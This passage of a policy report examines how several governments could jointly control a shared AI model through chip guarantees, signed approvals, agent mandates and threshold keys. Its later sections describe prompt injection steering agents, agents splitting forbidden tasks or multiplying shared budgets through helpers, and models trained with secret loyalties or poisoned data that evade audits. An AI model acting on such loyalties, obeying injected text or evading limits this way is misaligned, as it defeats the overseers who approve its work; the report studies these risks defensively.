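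Petrie and Aarne propose a development programme costing between $10 million and $100 million. Its four projects would deliver the enclosure, the guarantee processor, a reliable record of each chip's work and automatic checks of that record. Their estimates for the projects total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the parts. They would start with the network card that connects the chips to the rest of the data centre, because a company other than the chipmaker can replace it without waiting for new AI chips.

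If that went smoothly, installation might be possible within two to four years. Building the technology into the AI chips would be more secure but slower. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the new chips would displace older ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. Their goal was large-scale installation by 2027, which now looks unrealistic for anything beyond early versions.

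### American law and chip security

The US Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which could speed up some of this work. Lawmakers introduced the House bill in May 2025, and a committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page. By November the Senate had included the act in its annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, the last senator whose agreement was needed approved including it in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass that package.

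The act is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced American chips to China. One way to check a chip's location is to measure how quickly it replies to a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply to prove that no other chip answered in its place. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated the necessary identity checks on H100s.

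Accounts of what the act would require differ, partly because there are several versions. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Chip Security Act*, the Senate bill would require built-in location checks within 180 days. It would also require a one-year study of tamper prevention and of ways to verify a chip's work, both of which the government could later make compulsory. The House version also mandates location verification, according to a congressional committee statement cited in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the text the House committee passed in March does not require manufacturers to include location tracking or remote shutdown, and that it accepts some existing business practices as security measures.

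Under any of these versions, the United States alone would set the requirements. The act could still help a joint scheme by creating demand for chips with secure identities and, later, for tamper protection. Petrie and colleagues expected export controls to drive development in this way. But a rival would then be asked to trust security features built to enforce American policy.

### Could rivals trust the same chip?

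Suppose the nine governments belong to two rival blocs, and one bloc makes nearly all the advanced chips. The other bloc would want to be sure that the guarantee processor had no hidden way to read that bloc's data, switch off its machines or ignore the six-of-nine rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) sets out three routes to a design that both blocs could accept.

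The quickest option is to vet an existing design. The manufacturer would share its documents and source code, explain its choices, and let the other bloc's experts take apart randomly chosen chips. But companies design their products to resist ordinary criminals and competitors, and are under pressure to release new chips quickly. The security features may also be so closely tied to the rest of the chip that other manufacturers can't copy them.

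A careful review could still miss a weakness planted from the start. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Dual_EC_DRBG generates random numbers that computers use to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. If a guarantee processor had a similar weakness, its supplier could read the weights as they passed between chips, even if every signature and attestation was genuine.

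The blocs could instead design the parts together, and each could ask the other to justify every choice. If one side proposed an unusual constant or an unexplained connection, the other could insist on an alternative. This would take longer but make a weakness much harder to hide. Aarne and Petrie think joint design may be especially important for the enclosure, because experts can verify a processor's logic mathematically but have no comparable method for a physical barrier.

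If the blocs can't work together, each could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, with all data passing through both. If one bloc's processor secretly accepted a forged licence, the other's would reject it, the answers wouldn't match, and the device would lock. Governments outside the two blocs could also trust the device if they believed the blocs would not conspire. If the security parts from one bloc added 5% to the cost of a chip, parts from both might add 10%.

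However, this lets either bloc stop every device by making its own processor give a wrong answer, a power the founding agreement never granted. Petrie and Aarne suggest that three processors could vote, with two matching answers being enough, but then two dishonest suppliers could outvote an honest one. The blocs would also have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the answers. They could build one enclosure inside another, or each could make the enclosures for the other's chips.

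The blocs can't exchange guarantee processors in the same way, because a bloc that supplied the other's processors could hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to shut those processors down. A sensible arrangement might therefore put two separately made processors inside a jointly designed enclosure.

### Checking what the factory makes

Even a perfect chip design offers no protection if the factory secretly makes something else. Aarne and Petrie propose placing cameras and representatives of each bloc at every production site, then testing each batch at a separate facility chosen at random. Inspectors would also select about one in 1,000 finished devices for much more thorough tests, including detailed imaging to compare the chip with its design.

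If inspectors select each device with probability p and the factory has doctored n of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one doctored device is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Aarne and Petrie give this formula in a footnote but mislabel it as the chance of selecting none. At a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, the results are:

| Doctored devices | Chance of selecting at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
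| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Sampling therefore works well against a state that needs thousands of doctored chips to train a forbidden model, but poorly against theft of the weights, which may take only one doctored device. The figures also hold only if inspectors recognise any doctored chip they examine.

Random delivery helps with the rarer cases. If buyers can't choose which chips they receive, a state that buys a tenth of the factory's output has only a one-in-ten chance of receiving a particular doctored chip. To be sure of getting it, the state would also have to manipulate the deliveries, which gives the other governments another opportunity to catch it.

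### The dispute over off-switches

A joint licence for all work on a chip is an off-switch, which governments might adopt to control one dangerous model and later use in a dispute over trade or territory. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computing power would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main safeguard is to require approval from several major states, which would make it harder for one of them to use the system for its own ends. But four of the nine could still shut down a member's licensed chips by refusing to renew the licence.

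To limit this power, the chips could fall back on a basic set of rules when a licence expires. They might still run in small groups, or run particular models that the governments had approved permanently. A hospital could then keep using its approved medical model during a diplomatic crisis. But the rules would have to allow enough to weaken the off-switch without making expiry almost irrelevant. The governments also couldn't reliably correct a mistake in these rules, because they are meant to be a guarantee that nobody can take away.

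Opponents can also object that a later update could add location tracking and an off-switch to chips that had neither when a government bought them. To rule this out, engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a processor to recognise them, then enforce those definitions with firmware that nobody can change. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible, at least in early versions. They also doubt that whoever controls the rules would agree to such limits.

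They suggest the best way to respect these concerns would probably be to have the chips only verify how their owners use them, with no forced updates. This would remove the off-switch but also the joint licence, because the chips could show the other eight governments that the ninth had broken the agreement but could not stop it from doing so.

Binding commitments fall between the two. Each government would place its own chips under agreed rules that it could not remove for a fixed period, such as a year. The others could verify this before making the same commitment. If every government promised to renew three months early, the others would have three months' warning when one planned to leave. Nobody else could impose new rules on a government's chips, but the arrangement would last only as long as every member kept renewing.

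Manufacturers and their customers have practical objections as well. Transformer reports that semiconductor companies seem to dislike the Chip Security Act, although it requires much less than a joint licence. O'Gara and colleagues note that customers may fear losing trade secrets or having their work interrupted by false alarms. If each chip in a data centre of 100,000 had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each day, the data centre would have a false alarm about every ten days. If each alarm destroyed a chip, the operator would lose about 36 chips a year and might have to interrupt a training run each time.

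Supporters answer that better controls could allow more trade. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks protect privacy and would let American companies export more chips. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar argument for hardware controls in general but caution that governments might need extremely high confidence in them before relaxing export rules. The prospect of more trade may persuade a seller that would otherwise face an export ban. It offers less to a government that can already buy or make unrestricted chips. That government would be giving up control over its own machines and would probably want the same restriction on its rivals' chips in return.

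## What exactly would governments sign?

Split keys, enclaves and licensed chips all depend on a signed file, and the governments must decide what goes into it. If they sign only the hash of a model's weights, they approve every use of that model, but signing each instruction would require more review than nine civil services could handle. Companies already use signed permissions for AI agents that shop or handle documents, but issuing them on behalf of several governments is still only an idea.

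### Five things to approve

The governments could approve any of five objects, from a whole model down to a single request. The frequencies in the table are rough guesses.

| What they sign | What the file fixes | How often | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for a named site | Hash of the weights, serving program, site, expiry | A few times a year | Everything users ask the model to do |
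| Standing system prompt | Exact text, hash of the weights | Monthly | How the model interprets the text |
| Fine-tuning run | Base model, data, code, limits | Once per new version | What the model learns |
| Mandate | Type of task, resources, limits, expiry | Weekly | The individual steps |
| Single instruction | Exact words and attachments | At every use | How the model carries it out |

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends something close to the first of these for AI companies. Several people would have to authorise a model before it goes into use, and somebody independent would check that the running model matches the authorised version. A log would record who approved the model, which tests it passed and how it should behave.

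A system prompt is text that the operator places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. It is usually short enough for officials to read in full, but the model may not follow it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, consider plain-language rules too unreliable to be the only control, partly because a phrase such as "sensitive data" can change meaning with context. The governments should also approve the prompt and the weights as a pair. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a substituted prompt could activate behaviour someone has hidden in the model.

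The finer approvals depend on the coarser ones. A mandate, for example, should include the hashes of the weights and the system prompt, or the host could carry out an approved task with an unapproved model.

### The fields of a fine-tuning approval

Suppose the nine governments want a version of their model that is better at repairing power-grid software. Six of them might sign a file like this:

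| Field | Example | What the host could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Hash of version 4 | Start from a version nobody else has tested |
| Code | Hash of the training program and its settings | Change which behaviour the training rewards |
| Data | Hash of every file, in order of use | Add documents of its own |
| Compute cap | 10²¹ operations | Continue training for another purpose |
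| Required tests | Named tests, pass marks, three states to run them | Use the result before anyone checks it |
| Destination key | The governments' joint public key | Keep an unencrypted copy |
| Expiry and serial number | One run, to start by 1 March | Repeat the run until it gets a result it prefers |

The compute cap depends on the size of the model and the amount of training data. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A cap of 10²¹ would allow a restart after an early failure, but not training on twice as much data. The 10,000 chips in the earlier licensing example would finish this run in two and a half minutes. A monthly chip licence is therefore far too coarse to control fine-tuning, so the training program itself has to enforce the cap.

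The file can't include the finished model's hash because that model doesn't exist yet, so the finished model needs its own approval. Banerjee and Aarne explain that checking a model's integrity during training is hard because the weights keep changing, so there is no stable hash to compare against. If engineers could make training exactly repeatable, another state could run the same recipe and compare the results, but this needs more research.

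The host could also save the weights after every step for inspectors to examine. At two bytes per weight, each copy of this model would take 200 gigabytes, so 1,000 steps of fine-tuning would fill 200 terabytes. Saving every step of an original training run of 100,000 steps would take 20,000 terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne expect storage to be a serious obstacle.

### Why governments can't sign every instruction

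Suppose users send the shared model a million instructions a day, and an official in each of six governments spends a minute reading each one. The reading would take 100,000 hours a day, which would require 12,500 officials working eight-hour shifts, seven days a week. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, put ChatGPT's traffic at over 18 billion messages a week, more than 2,500 times the million a day assumed here.

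Even a government that could hire enough readers would struggle to keep them alert. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's programming tool and had to approve the commands it proposed. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one command on the screen with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

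The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an official guarding a dangerous model. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Still, the decline over a session is a bad sign for any office that approves requests all day.

A threshold can make this worse. If each of the nine governments independently noticed 13.6% of dangerous instructions, there would be a 73% chance that at least one noticed any given instruction. But a six-of-nine rule blocks an instruction only if at least four governments refuse, and the chance that four would notice it is 2.4%. A government that refuses an instruction should therefore have to tell the others why before they sign.

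The governments could instead leave individual instructions to an automatic reviewer. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In separate tests, it missed 12% of attacks designed to defeat it, and 7% after improvements. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. An automatic reviewer of this kind is also a trained model, so the governments would have to approve its weights and rules too.

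### Delegation by mandate

A mandate lets an AI agent (a model that plans and uses software tools to reach a goal) carry out a class of tasks without a new approval for each one. South and colleagues designed this kind of permission for individual users. The user registers the agent with an identity service, then signs a "delegation token" that identifies the user and the agent, lists what the agent may do and gives an expiry date. Other services can check the token before letting the agent act.

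*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which its permission lapses. Commercial protocols already include some of this. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates tied by hash to the contents of a transaction.

If six governments signed in the user's place, a mandate to defend power grids might contain:

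- **Task:** find flaws in power-grid software and draft repairs
- **Agent:** hashes of the weights, system prompt and agent program
- **Material:** source code that the grid's operator has supplied and signed
- **Tools:** a test copy of the software, with no internet connection
- **Limit:** 50,000 chip-hours, shared by all agents working on the task
- **Recipients:** the grid's operator and all nine governments
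- **Expiry:** 30 days

South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks from limits on resources, meaning the data and tools an agent can use. They recommend relying mainly on resource limits, because ordinary software can restrict an agent to a list of files but can't easily determine what a task is for. Under this mandate, the ninth state couldn't search its neighbour's grid unless the neighbour's operator had supplied the code. But if both countries bought their software from the same company, the ninth state could study its own copy and learn how to attack its neighbour's. Sending the results to everyone at once would at least let the neighbour start repairs immediately.

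The governments would also have to turn their agreement into rules a machine can apply. South and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate plain-language limits into structured rules for a person to review. The governments should sign the structured rules, because the machine enforces those.

Restrictions can still disappear later. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which a user allows an agent to send one summary to one recipient, but the system gives the agent a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks that permission correctly, so it lets the agent write to anyone.

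### Agents that write their own sub-tasks

Governments that sign a mandate give up the chance to examine individual steps. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent often receives its authority before its plan is complete, because it finds new material and chooses tools as it works. An agent that works for hours may use a method that none of the signers considered.

They suggest approving the work in stages. The agent would first explore with limited access, then look for a plan that stays within its existing permission, and request approval only if it needed more. People may also examine plans more carefully than single steps. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its tool presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so these figures don't show that they catch more dangers when reviewing plans.

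Agents can also pass parts of a task to other agents. Ibrahim and Li require permissions to become narrower at each step, so that an agent can't give away more authority than it has. This doesn't protect a shared limit. If the grid agent created ten helpers and gave each permission to use 50,000 chip-hours, every helper could obey its own limit while the group used ten times the approved total. In Zhou and Zhang's solution, each agent reserves part of the allowance in a shared record before using it. Agents working at several sites would all have to use the same record.

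The governments also need to know which agents are in the chain. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a formal result showing that one unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it. Even verified agents could split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. Some systems keep a history of each session and block prohibited combinations of actions, but someone has to specify those combinations adequately.

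Zhou and Zhang explain that withdrawing a mandate can prevent an agent from reading more data, but cancelling a request it has already sent to another service requires that service's cooperation. Nobody can recall information that has reached its recipient. As with chip licences, a 30-day term gives little control over an agent that could do serious harm in an afternoon.

The governments would also have to agree on who is responsible for any harm an agent causes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats delegation as a transfer of responsibility and accountability as well as authority. A government can't sensibly transfer responsibility and accountability to software, so each mandate should name a state that is accountable for the agent's actions.

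### When signers see the wrong request

A valid signature proves that somebody used a government's key, but the official who used it may have misunderstood the request. On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, although the transfer needed approval from at least three people. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the attackers had altered what the approvers saw.

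Bybit managed its approvals with software from another company, Safe{Wallet}. The attackers gained access through a Safe developer's computer and changed the code that the signers' browsers loaded. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* attributes the theft to North Korean operatives and reports that the screen showed what looked like a legitimate transfer to the intended destination. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, the signing device received a different transaction, which replaced the program controlling the wallet. The attackers obtained three valid signatures and emptied the wallet.

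The security firm Sygnia traced the attack to Safe's infrastructure and found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*. Safe confirmed the findings. A fourth or fifth signer would probably not have prevented the theft if every signer had used the same altered software.

Governments could reduce this risk with independent displays. Each government would turn the file into readable text using software that its own experts had written or checked. The signing device would show the exact data it was about to sign. For a hash, it would compare the value with one that the government's own laboratory had calculated. An attacker would then have to deceive six separate systems.

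The Bybit case supports this remedy indirectly, because the screen and the signing device had different data and an accurate second display could have revealed the mismatch. But officials would still have to read that display. The testers in Anthropic's study saw the dangerous command in plain text, and 86% of them approved it.

### Text that nobody signed

An agent reads documents, web pages and replies from other software, and its language model receives them as tokens, just as it receives its instructions. Text in a document can therefore steer the model even though no government signed that text. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In the grid example, a comment in the source code might cause the agent to report that a faulty component was safe. Every signature on the mandate would still be valid, and the records would show an approved agent doing an approved task.

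One remedy is to separate instructions from data. Zhou and Zhang describe CaMeL, a system in which one part plans the task and another processes the documents. A program tracks where each piece of information came from and checks it against the rules before the agent uses a tool. The governments could let only signed mandates into the planning part, so that a comment in the source code couldn't add a new recipient for the results.

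This protection is limited because the agent still has to act on what it reads. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a source that may answer only "yes" or "no" to the question of whether a draft is approved for release. A false "yes" could release a confidential document, so the system also has to check whether that source has the authority to approve the release.

Recent test results are encouraging, although they concern a different defence, which screens incoming text and checks each action. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each:

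| Model and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Three Claude models, automatic review | 0% |
| Same models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, and OpenAI updated its automatic review after the test. A state that could practise against the shared model for months would also pose a greater threat than a fixed set of 72 scenarios.

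Resource limits still help when a prompt injection succeeds. An agent without an internet connection can't send the weights or the grid's source code to a stranger, even if a malicious document leads it to try. It can still write a false report, so someone should check important findings by other means.

### Loyalties that predate the lock

A model may favour one government before the others have signed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) calls this a secret loyalty and compares such a system to a spy who appears to serve an institution while working for somebody else. In the nine-state project, engineers from one country might train the model to overlook certain flaws in the other countries' networks, and the hashes and attestations would still match.

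Researchers have built simple models with secret loyalties as test cases. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes an experiment with altered versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model family, that favoured a particular party under specific conditions. Auditors with realistic levels of access who could only question the models failed to distinguish them from ordinary ones. Asking directly never worked, even when the auditors knew the general form of the loyalty. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models with hidden behaviours for testing audit methods. Some have secret geopolitical loyalties, and direct questions don't reveal the models' hidden behaviours.

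These experiments show that such loyalties are possible, but not that any model governments use has one. The closest public case is Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its developer, xAI, said this was unintended.

The main remedy is for the governments to audit the training together from the start. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, proposes three measures: a tamper-proof record of all training data, audits of the finished model's behaviour and internal workings, and controls to stop anyone from swapping the weights or the prompt. Its author suspects that leading companies currently audit only the finished model.

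The note also says audits of behaviour alone could probably catch a secret loyalty today. The Qwen experiment suggests this is too optimistic for narrow loyalties, which appear only under particular conditions. A model that pursued one country's interests in every conversation would give auditors many more chances to notice.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of Interest* argues that the US executive branch has every reason to look for a model's loyalty to a company or a foreign power, but no incentive to look for loyalty to itself. In a nine-state project, joint audits would have an advantage over national ones because the other eight governments would have an incentive to look for that loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* points out that each loyalty has a specific beneficiary, which gives defenders a starting point. Auditors could give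 the model identical tasks and change only which country asks and which country the answer affects. With nine countries there are 72 such pairs, few enough to test each thousands of times.

However, the model might recognise a test, or favour its beneficiary only after a signal that the auditors don't know. Banerjee and Aarne write that inspecting a model's internal workings can often reveal hidden behaviour that questioning misses, but they consider all current methods significantly underdeveloped. They also cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion weights. Inspectors would have to find a similarly small number of documents among trillions of words.

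The inspectors would also need access to the weights and training data, which would give them a chance to steal both. They could work inside an enclave, as in the OpenMined trials, with tools that each government had obtained independently. If one state brought a finished model to the project without complete training records, the others couldn't recreate what was missing. They would have to either pay for a new, jointly supervised training run or accept a model that they could test only after training, and have another developer's model check its most important work.

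## How many governments must agree, and what if they cannot?

If k of n governments must approve an act, any n − k + 1 of them can block it, so raising k makes a dangerous approval harder but lets a smaller group block any act. Under a six-of-nine rule, the governments can lose three key shares and still use the model, while a thief who steals five shares can't use it. Under a seven-of-nine rule, they could withstand the theft of six shares but the loss of only two. The numbers of losses and thefts they can withstand always add up to n − 1, which is eight here, so with a fixed membership they can't improve one without worsening the other.

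### The Forethought proposal in numbers

Forethought's January 2026 proposal is specific enough to calculate with, although its author expects many of the details to be wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would follow equity, which the project would divide as follows:

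| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Non-member countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only |

Most decisions would need a simple majority of the votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six). The project would also encrypt the weights so that any six founders could decrypt them together.

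The voting and decryption rules don't match. If all the equity is counted, everyone except the United States holds a combined 48% of the votes, so no major decision can pass without the United States. But 28 of the 84 possible groups of six founders exclude the United States, and each could decrypt the weights without a valid vote.

A group of founders could also be able to unlock the model without having the votes to lawfully decide to deploy it. If the eight smaller founders held equal stakes, the United States and five of them would be in this position, with about 61% of the votes when a major decision needs two-thirds. All nine founders together hold 67%, barely above that threshold, so if nobody else voted, any founder with more than a third of a percentage point of the votes could block a major decision by refusing.

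The result changes if only voting equity counts. If companies bought the whole 23%, the voting equity would shrink to 77%, and the American share of the votes would rise to 52/77, or 67.5%. The United States would then meet the two-thirds requirement by itself and would need only the agreement of five other founders. The draft treaty in the proposal's appendix omits that second requirement, so under it the United States could deploy a model, release its weights or amend the treaty alone. It would lose this power once other countries had bought more than one percentage point of the equity on sale, provided that the countries in good standing also voted.

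A treaty would have to specify which equity counts. A difference of one percentage point shouldn't determine whether eight allies have a say in releasing the weights.

### A separate key part for the United States

The founders could make the lock match the voting rule more closely by splitting the key in two, as in the earlier example of a host state. The United States would hold one part, and any five of the other eight founders could recover the second. Unlocking the model would then take six founders including the United States, and the 28 groups of six that exclude the United States could no longer decrypt anything.

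If the United States alone had two-thirds of the votes, the repaired lock would match the rule for major decisions exactly. If the count included all the equity, the lock would still open for some groups that lacked enough votes. The founders could prevent this only by giving other shareholders parts of the key or by having the machine check a signed record of the vote.

One argument for keeping the original mismatch is that it protects the other founders if the United States leaves or refuses every request. Six of them could still open the model and run it on the half of the computing power that Forethought's draft treaty places in the other founding states. Forethought wants the encryption to guard against an American takeover of the project, and the repair would remove this protection. As a compromise, the founders could share the whole key a second time so that the other eight could recover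 it only by acting together. The United States could then veto any request that fewer than all eight supported.

The separate part also creates a single point of failure. If the United States lost it, five or even seven willing partners could not open the model. The United States could reduce this risk by dividing its part among three offices, any two of which could recover it. The part would then survive a fire or a broken device at one office, but a president could still order all three to refuse.

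### Absent holders and stolen shares

Suppose officials in each government can be reached 95% of the time, and a spy has a 10% chance of stealing each government's share. If these events are independent, the chances for different rules are:

| Rule | Who can block | Enough holders reachable | Enough shares stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | Any five | 99.997% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 6 of 9 | Any four | 99.94% | 1 in 16,000 |
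| 7 of 9 | Any three | 99.2% | 1 in 330,000 |
| 9 of 9 | Any one | 63% | 1 in 1 billion |
| United States and 5 of 8 | The United States, or any four others | 95% | 1 in 23,000 |

The 63% figure is 0.95 to the ninth power. For a threshold, availability is the sum of the probabilities of each number of reachable holders that meets the threshold. The repaired Forethought lock is available only about 95% of the time because it can never be more available than the United States. If the United States divided its part among three offices, each also reachable 95% of the time, the lock's availability would rise to 99.2%.

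Requiring all nine governments to agree looks excellent against theft but poor in every other respect. More than a third of the time, the group would be unable to act even if nobody objected. Requiring six of nine is a reasonable compromise on these assumptions, but the assumption of independence matters more than the choice between six and seven.

### Allies fail together

Five of the nine founders in the proposal belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Forethought chose them partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. Those arrangements would help them work together but could also make theft easier.

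If the five stored their shares in a common system, a spy who broke into it would get five shares at once, one short of the number needed. Suppose the spy had a 10% chance of breaking in and a 10% chance of stealing each of the other four shares. The chance of getting at least one of those four would be 34%, so the overall chance of the spy getting the key would be 3.4%, or about 1 in 29, compared with 1 in 16,000 if every theft were independent.

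The repaired lock would be no safer, because the five stolen shares would include the American part and four of the five others that the thief needs. Two changes would each reduce the risk to about 1 in 190. The first is to raise the threshold to seven, and the second is to keep it at six but require at least two of the four founders outside the Five Eyes. The second option would be available 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.2% for the first, but it would let any three of those four founders block the rest.

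Separate systems would help more than either rule. If nine governments bought the same signing device, one flaw could expose all nine of their shares, and no threshold would protect the key. The governments should therefore use devices from different makers and store their shares on separate networks.

Political decisions are often linked as well. A government that depends on an ally for its defence may sign when that ally asks, so six signatures don't always represent six separate judgments. The same dependence could produce four refusals at once. Nobody can reliably measure this effect, but it can make the choice of member governments matter more than the number of signatures required.

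### The internet's root key

The best-documented example of a threshold in long use comes from the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns internet names into numeric addresses. An extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures so computers can check that an address is genuine, and the chain of signatures begins with one root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, runs the system through an affiliate. It keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two American sites and normally uses it at a formal ceremony every three months.

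IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets different thresholds for different actions. Three of seven officers must take part to activate a device that holds the key. If both devices at a site fail, rebuilding them from backups can require five of seven recovery shares. The officers and the holders of recovery shares come from outside ICANN, its affiliate and Verisign, which also has a role in signing the root records. Each holder must prove once a year that they still have their share, so ICANN can discover a loss before it needs the backup.

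The holders are individuals, not governments, and they don't control the devices. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram from a 2008 US Commerce Department consultation, would have gone further by having several organisations act as root key operators, each holding a fragment of the key. In the system now in use, one organisation keeps all the equipment and outsiders help activate it, which is closer to a host state with eight partners.

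On 11 February 2020, staff preparing for a Root Key Signing Key (KSK) ceremony in California found that a safe containing essential equipment wouldn't open properly. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reported no danger to the key and no interruption of service, and named a replica site in Virginia as a fallback. According to The Register (2020), a locksmith spent two working days drilling out the lock. The safe was open by 15 February, and Davies (2020) announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that the ceremony would start that night.

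Every officer depended on the lock that failed, so more officers or a lower threshold would not have helped. The second site and the time left on the existing signatures gave ICANN time to make repairs. Nine governments would likewise need a second place to unlock the model and leases that last beyond the day of the meeting.

The pandemic then tested the three-officer threshold. If each of the seven officers were independently available 95% of the time, the chance that fewer than three would be available is about 1 in 170,000. Travel restrictions made that outcome a possibility at the forty-first ceremony, which ICANN had planned to hold in Virginia on 23 April 2020. Only three of the seven officers for that site lived in the United States, and one of them could not attend on the planned date.

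ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) lists four options, in order of preference:

1. Hold the ceremony as planned.
2. Choose another date and use only people based in the United States, with no spare officer if one fell ill.
3. Hold it near Los Angeles with only essential staff, without the required officers in the room.
4. Stop signing the root records and ask network operators around the world to switch off their checks.

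Without a ceremony, the checks would have begun to fail in July 2020, causing widespread outages. ICANN had four officers send their safe-deposit keys to its staff, who would stand in for them in California (Digital Watch, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, 2020). The Register reported that the ceremony would also produce nine months of signatures instead of three.

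ICANN had good reasons for this, and it kept an outside auditor and a live video stream. But the emergency procedure gave the officers' physical keys to the organisation the officers were supposed to check. ICANN acknowledged that its sites were designed to allow staff-only ceremonies in a disaster. An equivalent procedure for the shared model would let the host state unlock it whenever it could create an emergency or persuade its partners that one existed.

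The long signatures were a second concession. As more people depend on a system, it becomes harder to let its permission lapse and more tempting to approve nine months at once. If hospitals and power grids came to rely on the nine-state model, a 24-hour lease could become an annual one during the first serious crisis. IANA now has a safeguard that the governments could copy. The operator may prepare extra signatures in an emergency but must hold them back until they are within 180 days of expiring. This works because the operator is willing to follow the rule, but among rivals, a separate group of governments would have to hold the advance permissions.

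The arrangement is still in use. ICANN switched to a new root key on 11 October 2026 and plans to revoke the old one on 11 January 2027, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). ICANN reported that the switch went as planned but affected some systems.

### An election lost with one key

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not decrypt the results of its own election because one of three trustees irretrievably lost his part of the decryption key. The association had used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the votes, and all three trustees had to take part in decryption. This rule prevented any two of them from colluding to read votes or learn the outcome, according to the IACR's announcement, which is reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025).

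The association had to repeat the election for seven posts. According to heise online's *WTF*, the trustee resigned, and the association lowered the threshold to two of three and introduced a written procedure for handling keys. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* also describes the loss of the key.

The new threshold makes the result less likely to be lost but the votes easier to steal. If each trustee has a 5% chance of losing a key, the chance of losing the result falls from 14% to 0.7%. But if each key has a 10% chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief can read the votes rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 36. Secrecy might well deserve more weight than recovery in an election that the association can repeat. The experts' original threshold was therefore defensible, even though they handled one key badly.

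Governments couldn't replace a lost model so cheaply. If the encrypted weights were the only copy, losing too many shares of the key would mean training the model again. Losses also accumulate, whereas an absence ends when the official returns. Suppose each government has a 1% chance each year of losing its share, and nobody checks for missing shares. After ten years, a group that needs all nine shares would have a 60% chance of having lost the key, compared with 0.7% for a group that needs any six of the nine. Taking an annual inventory, as is done for the root key, and promptly replacing missing shares would make both figures much lower.

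### When the governments can't agree on new rules

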